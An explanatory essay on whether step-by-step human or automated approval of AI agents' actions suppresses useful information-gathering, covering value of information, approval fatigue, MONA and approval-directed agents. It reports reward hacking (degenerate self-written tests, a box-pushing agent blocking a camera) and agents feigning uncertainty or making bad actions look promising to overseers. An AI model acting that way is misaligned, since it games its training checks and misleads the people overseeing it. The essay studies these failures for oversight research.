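# Can overseers approve information-gathering actions whose value they cannot see?

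## Stepwise approval and the value of information

Stepwise approval is a way of supervising an AI agent in which an overseer judges each action on its own. The agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions such as reading a file, running a command or sending a message. The overseer may be a person or another program. Most actions advance the task, and an overseer can judge them by how much progress they make. Information-gathering actions, such as running a test, searching, asking the user a question or doing an experiment, are harder to judge because they do not advance the task themselves. Their value lies in how they might change the agent's later decisions.

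### A repair and a test

Suppose a software agent has to fix a fault that has one of two causes. Repair A works if the cause is X, and repair B works if the cause is Y. The agent can apply only one repair. The right one is worth 100, and the wrong one is worth 0. Running a test that reveals the cause subtracts 10 from this value.

The agent considers X and Y equally likely. If it picks a repair now, either choice is worth 50 on average. If it runs the test first, it will know the cause and apply the right repair, which is worth 100 in either case. The value of information is the expected value of the best choice after the result, minus the expected value of the best choice before it. Here that is 100 − 50 = 50. This doesn't include the test's cost of 10, so the net gain from testing is 40.

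The difference arises because the test lets the agent choose a repair after seeing the result. It can pick the best repair for each possible result and then average over the results, whereas without the test it has to average over the possible causes first and pick one repair for all of them. Choosing after the test can never do worse on average, because the agent can always ignore the result and pick the repair it would have chosen anyway. So the value of information is never negative for an agent deciding alone, though the net gain can be negative after subtracting the cost of the test.

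The same calculation works for other beliefs. If the agent gives cause X a probability *p*, its best repair without the test is worth 100 × max(*p*, 1 − *p*), and the information is worth 100 × min(*p*, 1 − *p*). For an agent 80% sure of X, the information is worth 20 and the net gain from testing is 10. The test is not worth running if the less likely cause has a probability below 10%.

Information is worth nothing when no possible result would change the choice. An agent that is certain of X will apply repair A whatever the test shows. A weak test can also be worthless to an agent that is uncertain. If the agent that is 80% sure of X uses a test that identifies the true cause only 70% of the time, a result pointing to X raises the probability of X to about 90%, and a result pointing to Y lowers it to about 63%. Either result changes the agent's belief, but repair A remains the better bet,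 so the expected value is 80 with or without the test.

Clinical statisticians use the same rule to decide when to end a trial. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) defines the value of enrolling another group of patients as the expected utility of the best decision with their data minus the expected utility of deciding now. It recommends stopping enrolment when this value falls below the cost per patient.

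### Where the measure comes from

The idea is much older than AI agents. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026), a study of what perception and prediction contribute to decisions, traces it at least to David Blackwell's work on comparing experiments, with later contributions from Dennis Lindley, Morris DeGroot and Ronald Howard. The repair example uses Howard's version, from the 1960s, which assigns a value to an uncertainty by comparing the decision made with it to the decision made without it.

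In 1956 Lindley proposed a different criterion, which was to choose the experiment with the largest expected drop in uncertainty, measured as Shannon entropy. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) notes that Lindley's original argument did not rest on decision theory. The weak test above reduces the agent's uncertainty on average, so it scores above zero on Lindley's measure, even though it is worthless to an agent that only has to choose a repair. Bernardo connected the two measures in 1979 by showing that maximising expected information is a special case of maximising expected utility, in which the "decision" is which probabilities to report. Bernardo wanted this connection because a scientist usually has no clear idea of the utility of the results. Everyone knows the payoffs in the repair example, but payoffs in research are mostly unknown, so an overseer asked to approve an experiment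 has to guess at the stakes as well as the odds.

Machine learning has its own versions of the idea. In active learning, a program chooses which examples a person should label for it, favouring those it expects to learn most from. In reinforcement learning, exploration means trying actions in order to learn, giving up some immediate reward. Writers on AI agents also use "exploration" in a different sense, for gathering information within a single task. For example, an agent that has finished training and always runs a test before a repair is gathering information about the fault, but not trying out new behaviour.

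In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) built a task much like the repair example. A coding agent had to answer a question about a data file whose format it could not see: which character separates the columns, which one marks quotations, and how many lines to skip at the top. It could run a test that revealed one of these facts, or guess the format from the file's name and run its code without testing. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and each test or run of code multiplied that reward by a set factor below 1. For a simpler version, in which a prize lies in one of several boxes, they prove that the agent should commit to a box once the probability that it holds the prize exceeds the factor, and check a box otherwise. A cost of 10 out of 100 corresponds to a factor of 0.9, so with two boxes their rule gives the same 90% threshold as the arithmetic above.

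The file-reading agent trained on this reward always ran at least one test before its first run of code, whether the penalty for running code was small or large compared with the penalty for testing. When Ding and colleagues gave the agent explicit probabilities for each format, it began to vary its behaviour with the penalties, and its average reward rose from 0.259 to 0.268. The fixed habit therefore did little harm in this setting, but the gain shows that an agent can test too much. A fall in the number of tests under a form of supervision could be an improvement, and whether it counts as suppression depends on how many tests are worth running.

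### Permission and reward

Stepwise approval comes in two forms, and they would suppress an action by different routes.

Users of coding agents are familiar with permission at run time. The agent proposes an action, and the software runs it only if the overseer agrees. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company's coding agent required approval by default for every file write and every shell command, which would include the test in the repair example. Some designs ask less often. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, suggest that an agent seek approval before consequential actions, such as completing an expensive purchase. In either design, an overseer suppresses an action by refusing it, but the refusal does not change the agent. In the repair example, the agent still proposes the test and, after a refusal, picks a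 repair on even odds.

Figures in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggest that users approve actions too readily rather than too rarely. Users approve 97% of single permission prompts, though they reject 39% of Claude's plans. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and the testers stopped it 13.6% of the time. They blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and since August 2026 it has replaced manual approval as the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans.

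These are a vendor's figures about its own product, and the testers were not working on their own code. Still, people who approve a dangerous command will probably approve a harmless test too, so tired users are unlikely to be blocking many tests in ordinary coding by refusing them outright. This may not hold in other settings, because the rejected plans show that people do push back when a proposal gives them something to think about, and an overseer in a laboratory or a power station would presumably read every line.

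The other form uses approval as the reward in reinforcement learning. A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick an action in each situation. For an agent built on a language model, the policy is the model. A reward is a number that the training process assigns to what the policy does. During training, the policy acts with some randomness and is adjusted to make the actions that led to higher reward more likely.

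An outcome reward depends on what actually happened. For example, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its Composer 2.5 model partly on tasks where it must rebuild a feature deleted from a working program, and the program's tests determine the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards over the whole task, so an early action can earn credit for a later success. In the repair example, testing and then applying the right repair earns −10 + 100 = 90, while guessing earns 50 on average. A policy trained on those totals will learn to test, even though the test by itself only loses 10.

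Outcome rewards are vulnerable to reward hacking, in which the agent gets a high reward in a way the designer did not want, for instance by arranging for a check to pass without doing the work. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) develops approval rewards as a response. The overseer scores each action by how useful it looks for the rest of the task, before anyone has seen its consequences. Since this score already includes the expected consequences, the agent should choose the action with the highest expected approval at each step, as *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) explains. Under approval rewards, the testing step no longer gets credit for the later repair, so without a good score from the overseer it is only a loss of 10. The case for testing therefore rests entirely on the overseer's estimate, which may start from different odds than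 the agent's.

An approval reward suppresses an action by teaching the agent not to propose it. Cursor's autocomplete tool, Tab, is trained this way, although it proposes edits rather than tests. Tab predicts a programmer's next change and displays it for the programmer to accept or ignore. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate their method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. The model therefore does best by showing nothing when it estimates that *p* is below 0.25. Using a more elaborate reward based on the same principle, the company trained a model that made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

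For autocomplete, the aim was fewer and better suggestions. But suppose the repair agent is trained on the simple version of that reward, and overseers approve its test one time in five. Proposing the test then earns 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05 on average, so training will push the agent towards not proposing it, even though the agent estimates that the test gains 40. After training, the agent goes straight to a repair, which works half the time, and the logs contain no refusals. This makes the second form more worrying for research on oversight, since counting refusals will not detect it.

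### Random error and a systematic lean

Overseers make mistakes under any scheme, and their mistakes alone do not show that stepwise approval suppresses information-gathering. An overseer whose errors are purely random refuses some good tests and approves some useless ones, with no bias toward refusal or approval. Using several overseers or many rounds of training will average out much of this error. Farquhar and colleagues tested something similar by adding random noise to accurate approval scores in a small simulated world where an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The agent behaved well more consistently when the scores were less noisy, but even under heavy noise they could find a setting that gave good performance without reward hacking, provided the training looked more than one step ahead.

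When a test and a direct repair are equally worthwhile on the best available evidence, overseers who approve the repair more often are biased against information-gathering. Adding overseers with the same bias makes the biased result more consistent instead of averaging it out. An obvious possible cause is private uncertainty, which is doubt that the agent has and the overseer cannot observe directly. The definition of bias refers to the best available evidence because an agent's doubt can be unfounded, and an overseer who rejects a test requested by a needlessly doubtful agent has made no error.

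A flawed training signal can lead an agent to gather too much information as well as too little. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a version of Cursor's coding agent that learned to ask users clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not be penalized for code it didn't write. The share of responses containing edits fell until the company changed the reward. The agent asked too many questions, though questions asked to avoid a penalty may not be aimed at getting information.

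The question, then, is whether judging actions one at a time, by an overseer who cannot see the agent's doubt, leads to fewer information-gathering actions than are worth their cost, and to a shortfall larger than random error would produce. Five positions on it, or on what to do about it, are worth keeping apart:

- Stepwise approval does hold back information-gathering, because an overseer who does not share the agent's doubt sees what a test costs and misses what it could change.
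- An overseer can approve such actions well enough by predicting what the agent will go on to do, which is the hope behind approval-directed agents and MONA.
- There is a loss and it is worth accepting, since, as Shah and colleagues put the trade-off, less exploration in training keeps an agent from discovering reward hacks as well as creative solutions.
- The overseer should approve a budget of time, money or permitted tools, and leave the agent to decide which tests to spend it on.
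- The overseer should wait for the result and judge the test by what it found, so that nobody has to foresee its value.

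## The case that stepwise approval holds back information-gathering

In the repair example, the agent considers causes X and Y equally likely, so it expects a net gain of 40 from a test that costs 10. Suppose the overseer is 95% sure that the cause is X. Applying repair A straight away then has an expected value of 95. Testing first guarantees the right repair, worth 100, but costs 10, which leaves 90. The test looks like a loss of 5 to the overseer, who refuses it.

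Both parties agree on what the test costs, how reliable it is and what each repair is worth, and the overseer's arithmetic is correct. They disagree only about the odds of X, but that difference cuts the value of the information from 50 to 5. Under stepwise approval, the overseer's figure determines whether the test is run.

Imperfect tests can look even worse to the overseer. Suppose the test identifies the true cause 90% of the time. It raises the agent's expected value from 50 to 90, which is much more than the test costs. But if the result pointed to Y, the overseer would still think X about 68% likely and choose repair A. At the overseer's odds, the test is therefore worthless even if it is free. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) describes a range of beliefs within which a person's present choice stays best. The overseer, at 95%, is well inside that range,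 while the agent, at 50%, is at its edge.

The overseer's 95% confidence in X may have been reasonable at first. Perhaps most faults of this kind come from X, and the agent also started at 95%. It then read the logs and found an error message 19 times as likely under Y as under X, which made X and Y equally likely. An overseer who has not read the logs is still at 95%. Keeping up with an agent is hard. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), effective supervision requires a mental model of the large and varied stream of information the agent generates as it works, and users have to maintain that model while pursuing their own goals with the agent.

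Steven Byrnes made a similar argument about AI in 2023, in an essay now titled *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*. The essay discusses an agent whose only training signal comes from audits of single proposed steps. Farquhar and colleagues confirm that this is the same idea as MONA. In one example, the agent is designing a cheaper lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance for cars. It proposes buying a $225 laser safety standard because it is unsure how to calculate a legal limit.

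The auditor cannot tell whether the agent really is unsure, because it may already know the answer and have learned that claiming to be unsure earns a good score. The auditor can check only whether they would be unsure themselves. That is a poor guide, because the agent knows more about the project, while the auditor has more time for this one step and a lifetime of other experience. Byrnes concludes that such training can at best produce an agent that proposes steps that look to the auditor as if they might resolve the agent's doubts. He thought this might do no harm, or even help, in the systems of 2023, but expected it to become a very large handicap for more powerful agents that figure things out and learn from their mistakes.

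### Telling instead of testing

An overseer who is 95% sure of X can also tell the agent to apply repair A. If the overseer is right in 95 of every 100 such cases, telling is worth 95 and testing is worth 90, so refusing the test is the better decision. The agent expects to gain 40 from testing only because it doesn't know what the overseer knows.

Refusal can lose value when overseers are overconfident. If overseers who feel 95% sure are right only 80% of the time, telling is worth 80, and each refusal loses 10 on average. The break-even point is 90% accuracy, so overseers can be somewhat overconfident without causing harm.

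Refusal also loses value when the overseer does not tell the agent about its confidence in repair A. An overseer can refuse a permission prompt or give a low score in training without mentioning repair A. An agent that learns only that it may not test will still guess, which is worth 50, compared with 90 for testing. Both figures are the same under the overseer's own odds, so an overseer who thought about what the agent would do next would approve the test or tell the agent about repair A. The agent could also ask the overseer which cause is more likely, which might be the easiest test available.

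Telling the agent may fail if it trusts its own evidence more than the overseer's word. *Information Validates the Prior* (2020) considers two people who start from different beliefs and know that they do. Both expect a more informative experiment to bring them closer together on average, and a fully informative one to end the disagreement. In the repair example, the overseer is 95% sure that the test would lead the agent to accept X. An overseer who can't persuade the agent in any other way has a reason to approve a test they consider unnecessary.

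The overseer can also value a test more than the agent does. Suppose the agent has traced the fault and is 95% sure of X, while the overseer considers X and Y equally likely. The overseer expects to gain 40 from the test, and the agent expects to lose 5. The overseer would approve the test, and might refuse to let the agent apply repair A until it has run it. If the agent's confidence is warranted, the test is needless. Byrnes's auditor could make the same mistake by paying for a safety standard whose contents the agent already knows. An overseer who cannot see the agent's doubt will therefore misjudge some tests, but this alone doesn't determine whether the agent runs too few or too many.

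### Which way the errors lean

Permission prompts shift the overseer's errors towards refusing useful tests, because only the agent proposes tests. An agent that is sure of a problem's cause does not propose a test, so the overseer has no needless test to approve. A test runs only if both the agent and the overseer consider it worthwhile, so no more tests run than either would run alone. If each would run about the right number alone, together they will run too few. This changes if the overseer can also demand tests.

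Approval rewards don't have this built-in bias, because overseers may also give high scores to tests that the agent doesn't need. The direction of any bias depends on whether overseers tend to be overconfident or underconfident about the questions that come up. Overseers who rely on what is usually true will be overconfident in unusual cases, such as the fault with the odd error message, where a well-informed agent has most reason to test. Overseers who are new to a subject and have no firm view may approve almost any test that sounds sensible.

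It also matters who pays for the information. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) models a principal who delegates a decision to one of several agents with different beliefs. Other things being equal, the principal prefers a more uncertain agent, because that agent gathers more information and makes better choices. But in this model the agent bears the cost of gathering it. An overseer who also has to pay for the tests has less reason to prefer an uncertain agent.

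So far the overseer has ignored the evidence that the request itself provides. In the repair example, an agent proposes the test only if it thinks the less likely cause has a probability of at least 10%. If the overseer knows this and trusts the agent's reading of the logs, the request is enough to justify approval.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives an example in which an accident happens because the overseer does not learn from requests. A warehouse robot's sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, so grabbing an item at high speed will probably bring down the stack. The human operator cannot see this and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. The grab is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not, which averages to 49 at the operator's odds, so the operator would allow it even if the robot asked for a check.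 Asking reduces the payoff by 100, so the robot doesn't ask, and the accident follows. If the operator instead treats a request as evidence of a hazard, the robot asks and the operator stops the grab.

Tong's robot wants the operator to check an action rather than approve a test, and the operator errs by permitting too much rather than too little. In both cases, the overseer relies on their own probability estimates and doesn't use what the agent knows. Tong's remedy works because the robot and the operator have the same goal, so the robot has no reason to ask for a check when nothing is wrong. An agent rewarded for getting approval might claim to be unsure whenever that would persuade the overseer. An overseer who can't tell good requests from bad ones may have to refuse both.

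This argument assumes that the overseer considers each request, but tired users of coding agents often don't. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee agents, adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. They described approving actions without necessarily thinking about the content, and they often judged only the visible result. The argument therefore applies best to expert overseers with firm opinions who read what the agent proposes.

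### Gross and Bergstrom's model of peer review

Scientists who apply for grants are in a similar position to the agent, because a panel must approve a study before anyone knows its result. Gross and Bergstrom (2021), in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, model how this review affects which questions scientists pursue, and compare it with the review of completed studies that most journals use.

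In their model, an experiment is valuable because it changes what people believe. To value one in advance, a person multiplies the probability of each possible result by the value of the change in belief it would cause, then adds up the products. When people disagree, the total depends on whose beliefs supply the probabilities and whose beliefs are supposed to change. *Peer review, risky research, and the incentives scientists face* (Gross, 2023) arranges these two choices in a two-by-two grid, which gives four valuations.

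Gross and Bergstrom give the example of an experiment that would settle whether there is life on Mars. Already, 70% of scientists in the field are almost certain there is no life, and the other 30% are almost certain there is. Scientists value the result at 1 if it surprises them and at 0 if they expected it.

| Who values the experiment | Whose beliefs supply the probabilities | Whose beliefs are to change | Value of the Mars experiment |
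|---|---|---|---|
| A curious investigator | The investigator's | The investigator's | 0 |
| An investigator who wants to publish | The investigator's | Other scientists' | 0.3 or 0.7 |
| Reviewers who consider their own learning | Each reviewer's | The same reviewer's | 0 |
| Reviewers who consider the community | Each reviewer's | Other scientists' | 0.42 |

The curious investigator expects to learn nothing from the experiment. An investigator who wants to publish expects to surprise the people who disagree. If she is sure there is no life, that is 30% of the community, so the experiment is worth 0.3 to her. If she is sure there is life, it is the other 70%, so the experiment is worth 0.7. Reviewers who consider only their own learning all expect the experiment to confirm what they think, so they value it at 0. If reviewers with the same beliefs instead consider what the community would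 learn, 70% of them value it at 0.3 and 30% at 0.7, for an average of 0.42.

Beliefs are usually less extreme than this, so Gross and Bergstrom value partial changes in belief with a scoring rule, which assigns a penalty to a forecast once the truth is known. Their numerical example uses the Brier score, in which the penalty for giving a claim probability *p* is (1 − *p*)² if the claim is true and *p*² if it is false. The general model allows any strictly proper rule, meaning one that gives people the lowest expected penalty only when they report what they believe.

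The value of a result is how much a person thinks it has improved their forecast. Let *P* be their beliefs before the result, *Q* their beliefs after it, and *S*(*P*, *x*) the penalty for holding *P* when the truth is *x*. The value is the average of *S*(*P*, *x*) − *S*(*Q*, *x*) over the possible truths *x*, weighted by their probabilities under *Q*. For the Brier score and two rival claims, this simplifies to (*q* − *p*)², where *p* and *q* are the probabilities the person gives one of the claims before and after the result.

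In the repair example, a perfect test moves the agent from 50% to either 0 or 100%, and either change is worth 0.25. The overseer, who starts at 95%, expects a 95% chance of moving to 100%, worth 0.0025, and a 5% chance of dropping to 0, worth about 0.90. The average is about 0.05, a fifth of the test's value to the agent.

Gross and Bergstrom next consider an investigator who disagrees with everyone else in the field. To publish, this investigator does best to choose a question where they are certain of the answer and their peers are mostly, but not completely, convinced of the opposite. Peers who are completely sure would dismiss a surprising result as a fluke. A grant panel removes this opportunity because it uses its own beliefs to judge both how likely each result is and how much that result would change those beliefs. The investigator therefore has to propose questions for which the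 panel thinks either answer is equally likely, whatever the investigator believes.

The pattern is similar when beliefs vary across the community. In a simulation, each investigator drew 15 questions from a common pool and pursued the most promising. Investigators who wanted to publish mostly chose questions on which beliefs varied a lot and the community was somewhat sceptical of the claim they favoured. When investigators needed a grant from reviewers who judged proposals by how much the reviewers themselves would learn, they chose questions that nearly everyone saw as a toss-up. When reviewers considered how much the community would learn, investigators proposed experiments that would settle mild controversies. Gross and Bergstrom prove that, if an experiment reveals the truth conclusively and the average belief is held fixed, disagreement lowers a proposal's value to reviewers who consider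 their own learning and raises it for those who consider their peers' learning.

### From grant panels to agents

The overseer who refuses the test in the repair example is like a reviewer who considers only their own learning. An overseer could instead ask how the result would change the agent's choice. Gross and Bergstrom's appendix extends the model from forecasts to any decision, and includes a formula for how much one person loses by being uncertain, as judged by someone with different beliefs. Suppose the agent thinks Y is 60% likely and will apply repair B unless it tests. The overseer gives repair B a 5% chance of working, so by the overseer's estimate the test raises the expected value from 5 to 100. An overseer who will leave the choice to the agent should therefore value the test at 95, far more than the agent does.

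To make this calculation, the overseer must know what the agent believes. In the model, all investigators have a working understanding of how beliefs vary among their peers, but an overseer lacks that understanding when the agent's uncertainty is private. Gross and Bergstrom suspect that reviewers fall back on their own beliefs when a proposal is far from their expertise, because they know less about where the field disagrees. *Choose Your Moments* offers some support for this. In its choice experiment, biomedical researchers preferred to fund proposals that divided reviewers, especially when the researchers were experts on the topic. An overseer who can't see the agent's doubt is in the position of the less expert reviewer.

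The model also assumes that everyone agrees on how likely each result would be if a given claim were true, but an overseer who does not understand the agent's test may disagree about that too. The model compares questions of similar importance without subtracting the cost of answering them, but the overseer's refusal in the repair example depends on the cost of 10.

The incentives also differ, because a scientist gains by surprising other scientists, while a repair agent gains by fixing the fault, whether or not the overseer is surprised. Since approval depends only on the approver's beliefs, prior review discourages a confident investigator in the model from challenging a sceptical field, and it stops a doubtful agent in the repair example from checking what a confident overseer takes for granted.

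Gross and Bergstrom describe how review shapes the choice of questions, without judging whether the result is good for science or whose beliefs are correct. A panel with a fixed budget that turns down one study can fund another, so in their model prior review changes which experiments scientists do, not how many. But an agent that cannot run a test may go straight to a repair, which reduces the number of tests. Evidence from real grant programmes therefore bears more directly on which inquiries approval favours than on how many take place. Prior review may not be the only thing that discourages risk. In a later model, whose abstract appears in the Research on Research Institute's *Can scientific productivity be optimized?*, Gross and Bergstrom find that risky research also suffers because nobody can observe how much risk a scientist takes or how much effort they make.

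### Several approvals in a row

Many inquiries take more than one step. To find the cause of a fault, an agent might have to copy the data, install a tool, reproduce the fault, record what happens and compare the record with one from a working system. It learns nothing useful until the last step. If an overseer approves each of these five steps 80% of the time, independently of the others, and one refusal ends the inquiry, the agent finishes about 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

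The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied the same kind of multiplication in organisations. In *Human fallibility and economic organization* (1985), a hierarchy carries out a project only if two levels both approve it, while a "polyarchy" carries it out if either of two evaluators does. If each evaluator approves good projects 80% of the time, the hierarchy accepts 64% of them and the polyarchy 96%. If each approves bad projects 30% of the time, the hierarchy accepts 9% of them and the polyarchy 51%. Which does better depends on how many projects are good and how much harm the bad ones do. Repeated approval also helps an overseer screen out bad inquiries, because a useless five-step inquiry with a 30% chance of approval at each step would almost never finish.

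Multiplying approval rates across steps enlarges an existing bias against information-gathering. It doesn't create the bias, because it affects any task that is useful only once finished, including a repair. If an overseer approves each step of a five-step repair 95% of the time and each step of a five-step inquiry 80% of the time, the repair finishes 77% of the time and the inquiry 33%, so a gap of 15 percentage points at each step becomes 44 over the whole task.

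An agent that foresees refusals may not start an inquiry. Suppose an agent is 85% sure of X, so that perfect information is worth 15, and the cost of 10 is divided equally over the five steps. If approval is guaranteed, the inquiry yields a net gain of 5 on average. If each step has an 80% chance of approval, the agent can expect to spend about 5.4 and gain about 4.9 in information, so it does better to guess without sending the overseer a request.

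The 33% figure depends heavily on the approvals being independent and the refusals final. An overseer who understands the purpose of the inquiry and approves the first step will probably approve the rest, and if the five decisions always agree, the agent finishes 80% of the time. If the agent instead gets one more independent attempt at each refused step, its chance of success per step rises to 96%, and its chance of finishing rises to 82%. Coding agents do get further attempts. When the automated check in Anthropic's coding agent blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer route or asks the user, and the software returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic also reports that its users approve 97% of prompts. At that rate, five independent prompts would all be approved 86% of the time, even without further attempts.

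Training scores each step separately, so approval rewards do not multiply in this way. With the simple reward that Cursor uses as an illustration, a step with an 80% chance of approval earns 0.55 on average, so training would encourage all five steps. But if overseers approve one of the five less than a quarter of the time, training pushes the agent away from that step, and the other four are useless without it.

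## The case that an overseer can approve it by predicting what the agent will do

The overseer in the repair example refuses the test after comparing it with applying repair A, which they would do in the agent's place. But the agent will be making the repair, and it will guess if it cannot test. An overseer who predicts what the agent will do next may approve a test that they would never run themselves. If overseers can reason like this, judging actions one at a time need not discourage agents from investigating.

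### Approval-directed agents

In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed agents that act on approval instead of pursuing goals. In his essay, available on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*, the agent estimates how highly the overseer would rate each possible action if the overseer considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

Such an agent takes only actions that look good to both itself and the overseer, so Christiano describes the quality of its decisions as limited by the less capable of the two. A chess program of this kind would play moves that the overseer thinks are good, which may not be the best moves.

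Christiano expected the limit to be less restrictive than it sounds. The rating is hypothetical, so the imagined overseer can spend far longer on a decision than any real one could, with help from assistants and powerful computers. The overseer can also rate very small decisions. For example, they could rate a chess program's choices about which lines of play to explore, and the final move would follow from what the program finds. He thought that a system built this way could be much smarter than its overseer.

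Exploring a line of play is an information-gathering action, though the essay doesn't discuss experiments by name. Christiano expects overseers to approve two other such actions, performing a calculation and consulting the overseer. In high-stakes settings, he would sometimes require an agent to consult the overseer even when it already knows the answer, so that it also asks when it wrongly believes it knows.

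The way the overseer assigns ratings determines whether the agent tests when it should. In Christiano's example, the agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes the overseer knows whether it will hold. Suppose the overseer always gives a rating of 1 to the action that is actually best and 0 to everything else. The agent then expects a rating of 0.99 for driving across and 0.01 for staying put, so it drives across.

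The same scheme would rule out the test in the repair example. If the overseer knows the cause, the best action is always the right repair, so the test gets a score of 0. An agent that considers X and Y equally likely expects 0.5 for either repair and 0 for the test, so it guesses at a repair instead of running the test.

Christiano suggests two remedies and recommends using both. The overseer can give the top rating to the action that is best given what the agent knows. Here that would be the test, but the overseer has to know that the agent is unsure. The overseer can also make the ratings reflect how good each possible outcome is, giving the right repair 100, the wrong one 0 and the test 90. The agent doesn't know which repair is right, so it expects 50 from either and 90 from the test, and it runs the test. If it were 95% sure of X, it would expect 95 from repair A and skip the test.

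Ratings based on outcomes therefore work despite the agent's private uncertainty, at least when the overseer knows the cause. The overseer gives the same ratings to a doubtful agent and a confident one, but the agent's doubt determines which action has the highest expected rating. The problem is harder when the overseer wrongly thinks they know the cause.

### How MONA works

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, turns a similar idea into a training method. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent in state *s* learns to choose the action *a* that maximises the immediate reward plus the expected sum of all later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues replace that sum with a score from the overseer, so that the agent maximises

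*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*),

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward for this step and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The optimisation is short-sighted, or myopic, because nothing that happens after this step affects the reward for it. Any foresight has to come from the overseer.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through two or more steps, none of which would earn it alone. An overseer may not realize that the first step prepares for the second, but ordinary training reinforces the first step anyway. Under MONA, the later reward doesn't reinforce the earlier step, so the agent has nothing to gain by preparing a hack, even if it could work out how.

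The paper makes this precise with a diagram of causes and effects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in training. In ordinary training, these paths run through every later state and reward, but in MONA they stop at the present step. The agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer's score for the present action, for example by making a bad action look promising, and MONA does not protect against hacks that need only one step.

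Farquhar and colleagues also prove that the MONA agent is optimal if the overseer's score equals the value that a perfect agent would go on to achieve. If the score instead equals what a particular expert would go on to achieve, the agent does at least as well as the expert. These results are encouraging for tests, but the proofs assume that the agent and the expert face the same state, so they don't cover an overseer who is 95% sure of X supervising an agent that has read the logs.

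### Writing tests and pushing boxes

In the paper's main experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, solved short programming problems in two steps. First it wrote ten tests, each with an input and the correct output. Then it wrote a program, and its reward depended on how many of its own tests the program passed. A separate copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem.

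This made a hack possible. One of the problems was to decide whether a triangle has at least two equal sides. Ten tests that all use such triangles would be correct, but a program that always answers "True" would pass them all. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests like these, which all have the same correct output. The model's measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on good tests that the researchers had held back. With the same scores, MONA produced a model that had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs. The pattern held across ten training runs for each method.

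Tests with only one correct answer have little value of information, because they cannot distinguish a working program from a useless one. In this experiment, the outcome reward made the agent's tests worse, and removing the credit from later steps prevented this. This is evidence that outcome rewards don't always favour good inquiry. It is weaker evidence that overseers can recognise an informative test, since the scorer ignored coverage under both methods. The MONA model presumably wrote varied tests because it already tended to, and nothing rewarded it for changing.

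The box-pushing experiment from the first section examines the quality of the overseer's foresight more closely. An agent moves around a grid containing two boxes, a hole and a camera. It earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, and the task ends when the camera detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box, get both boxes into the hole and collect the reward twice.

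The researchers based the approval score on how well an honest agent could expect to do from each position. With accurate scores, an agent that looked only one step ahead pushed in a single box, while agents that looked further ahead learned to block the camera. When the researchers added heavy noise to the scores, the agent had to look further ahead to finish the task.

These results provide little evidence about information-gathering, because the agent had nothing to find out. Its training method used a complete description of the grid and every move's effect, so no test could have changed its plans. The noise was also random, unlike the errors of an overconfident overseer.

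### Six ways to decide what to approve

MONA requires an approval score but doesn't specify how to produce it. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways, in roughly decreasing order of safety. In the repair example, whether the test looks worthwhile depends on which way is used. The overseer is again 95% sure that the cause is X, and the agent thinks X and Y are equally likely. Where the table depends on what really happens, or on someone who has read the logs, it is calculated as if the agent is right, with X and Y each causing half of these faults.

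| How the approval is set | Who finishes the repair | Value of testing first | Value of repairing now |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overseer imagines finishing the task | The overseer | 90 | 95 |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be as the agent carries on | The agent | 90 | 50 |
| A better predictor, such as a research team, makes either of these judgments | The predictor or the agent | 90 | 50, if the predictor has read the logs |
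| The overseer really finishes the task, in a simulator or in the world | The overseer | 90 | 50 |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | The agent | 90 | 50 |
| The agent finishes the task in the world, and the overseer scores the result | The agent | 90 | 50 |

An overseer who imagines finishing the task refuses the test, as in the previous section. Farquhar and colleagues consider this approach one of the safest because it rewards only actions that would help the overseer. They also consider it probably too conservative, because the overseer has to be able to carry out the whole plan.

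An overseer who predicts what the agent will do values the test at 90 and a guess at 50, whatever the odds of X are. The overseer can therefore approve the test even if they are 95% sure of X and expect the result to point to X. They need to know that the agent is unsure, but they don't need to know what the test will find. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to often be the right approach, and they used it in their experiment with programming problems.

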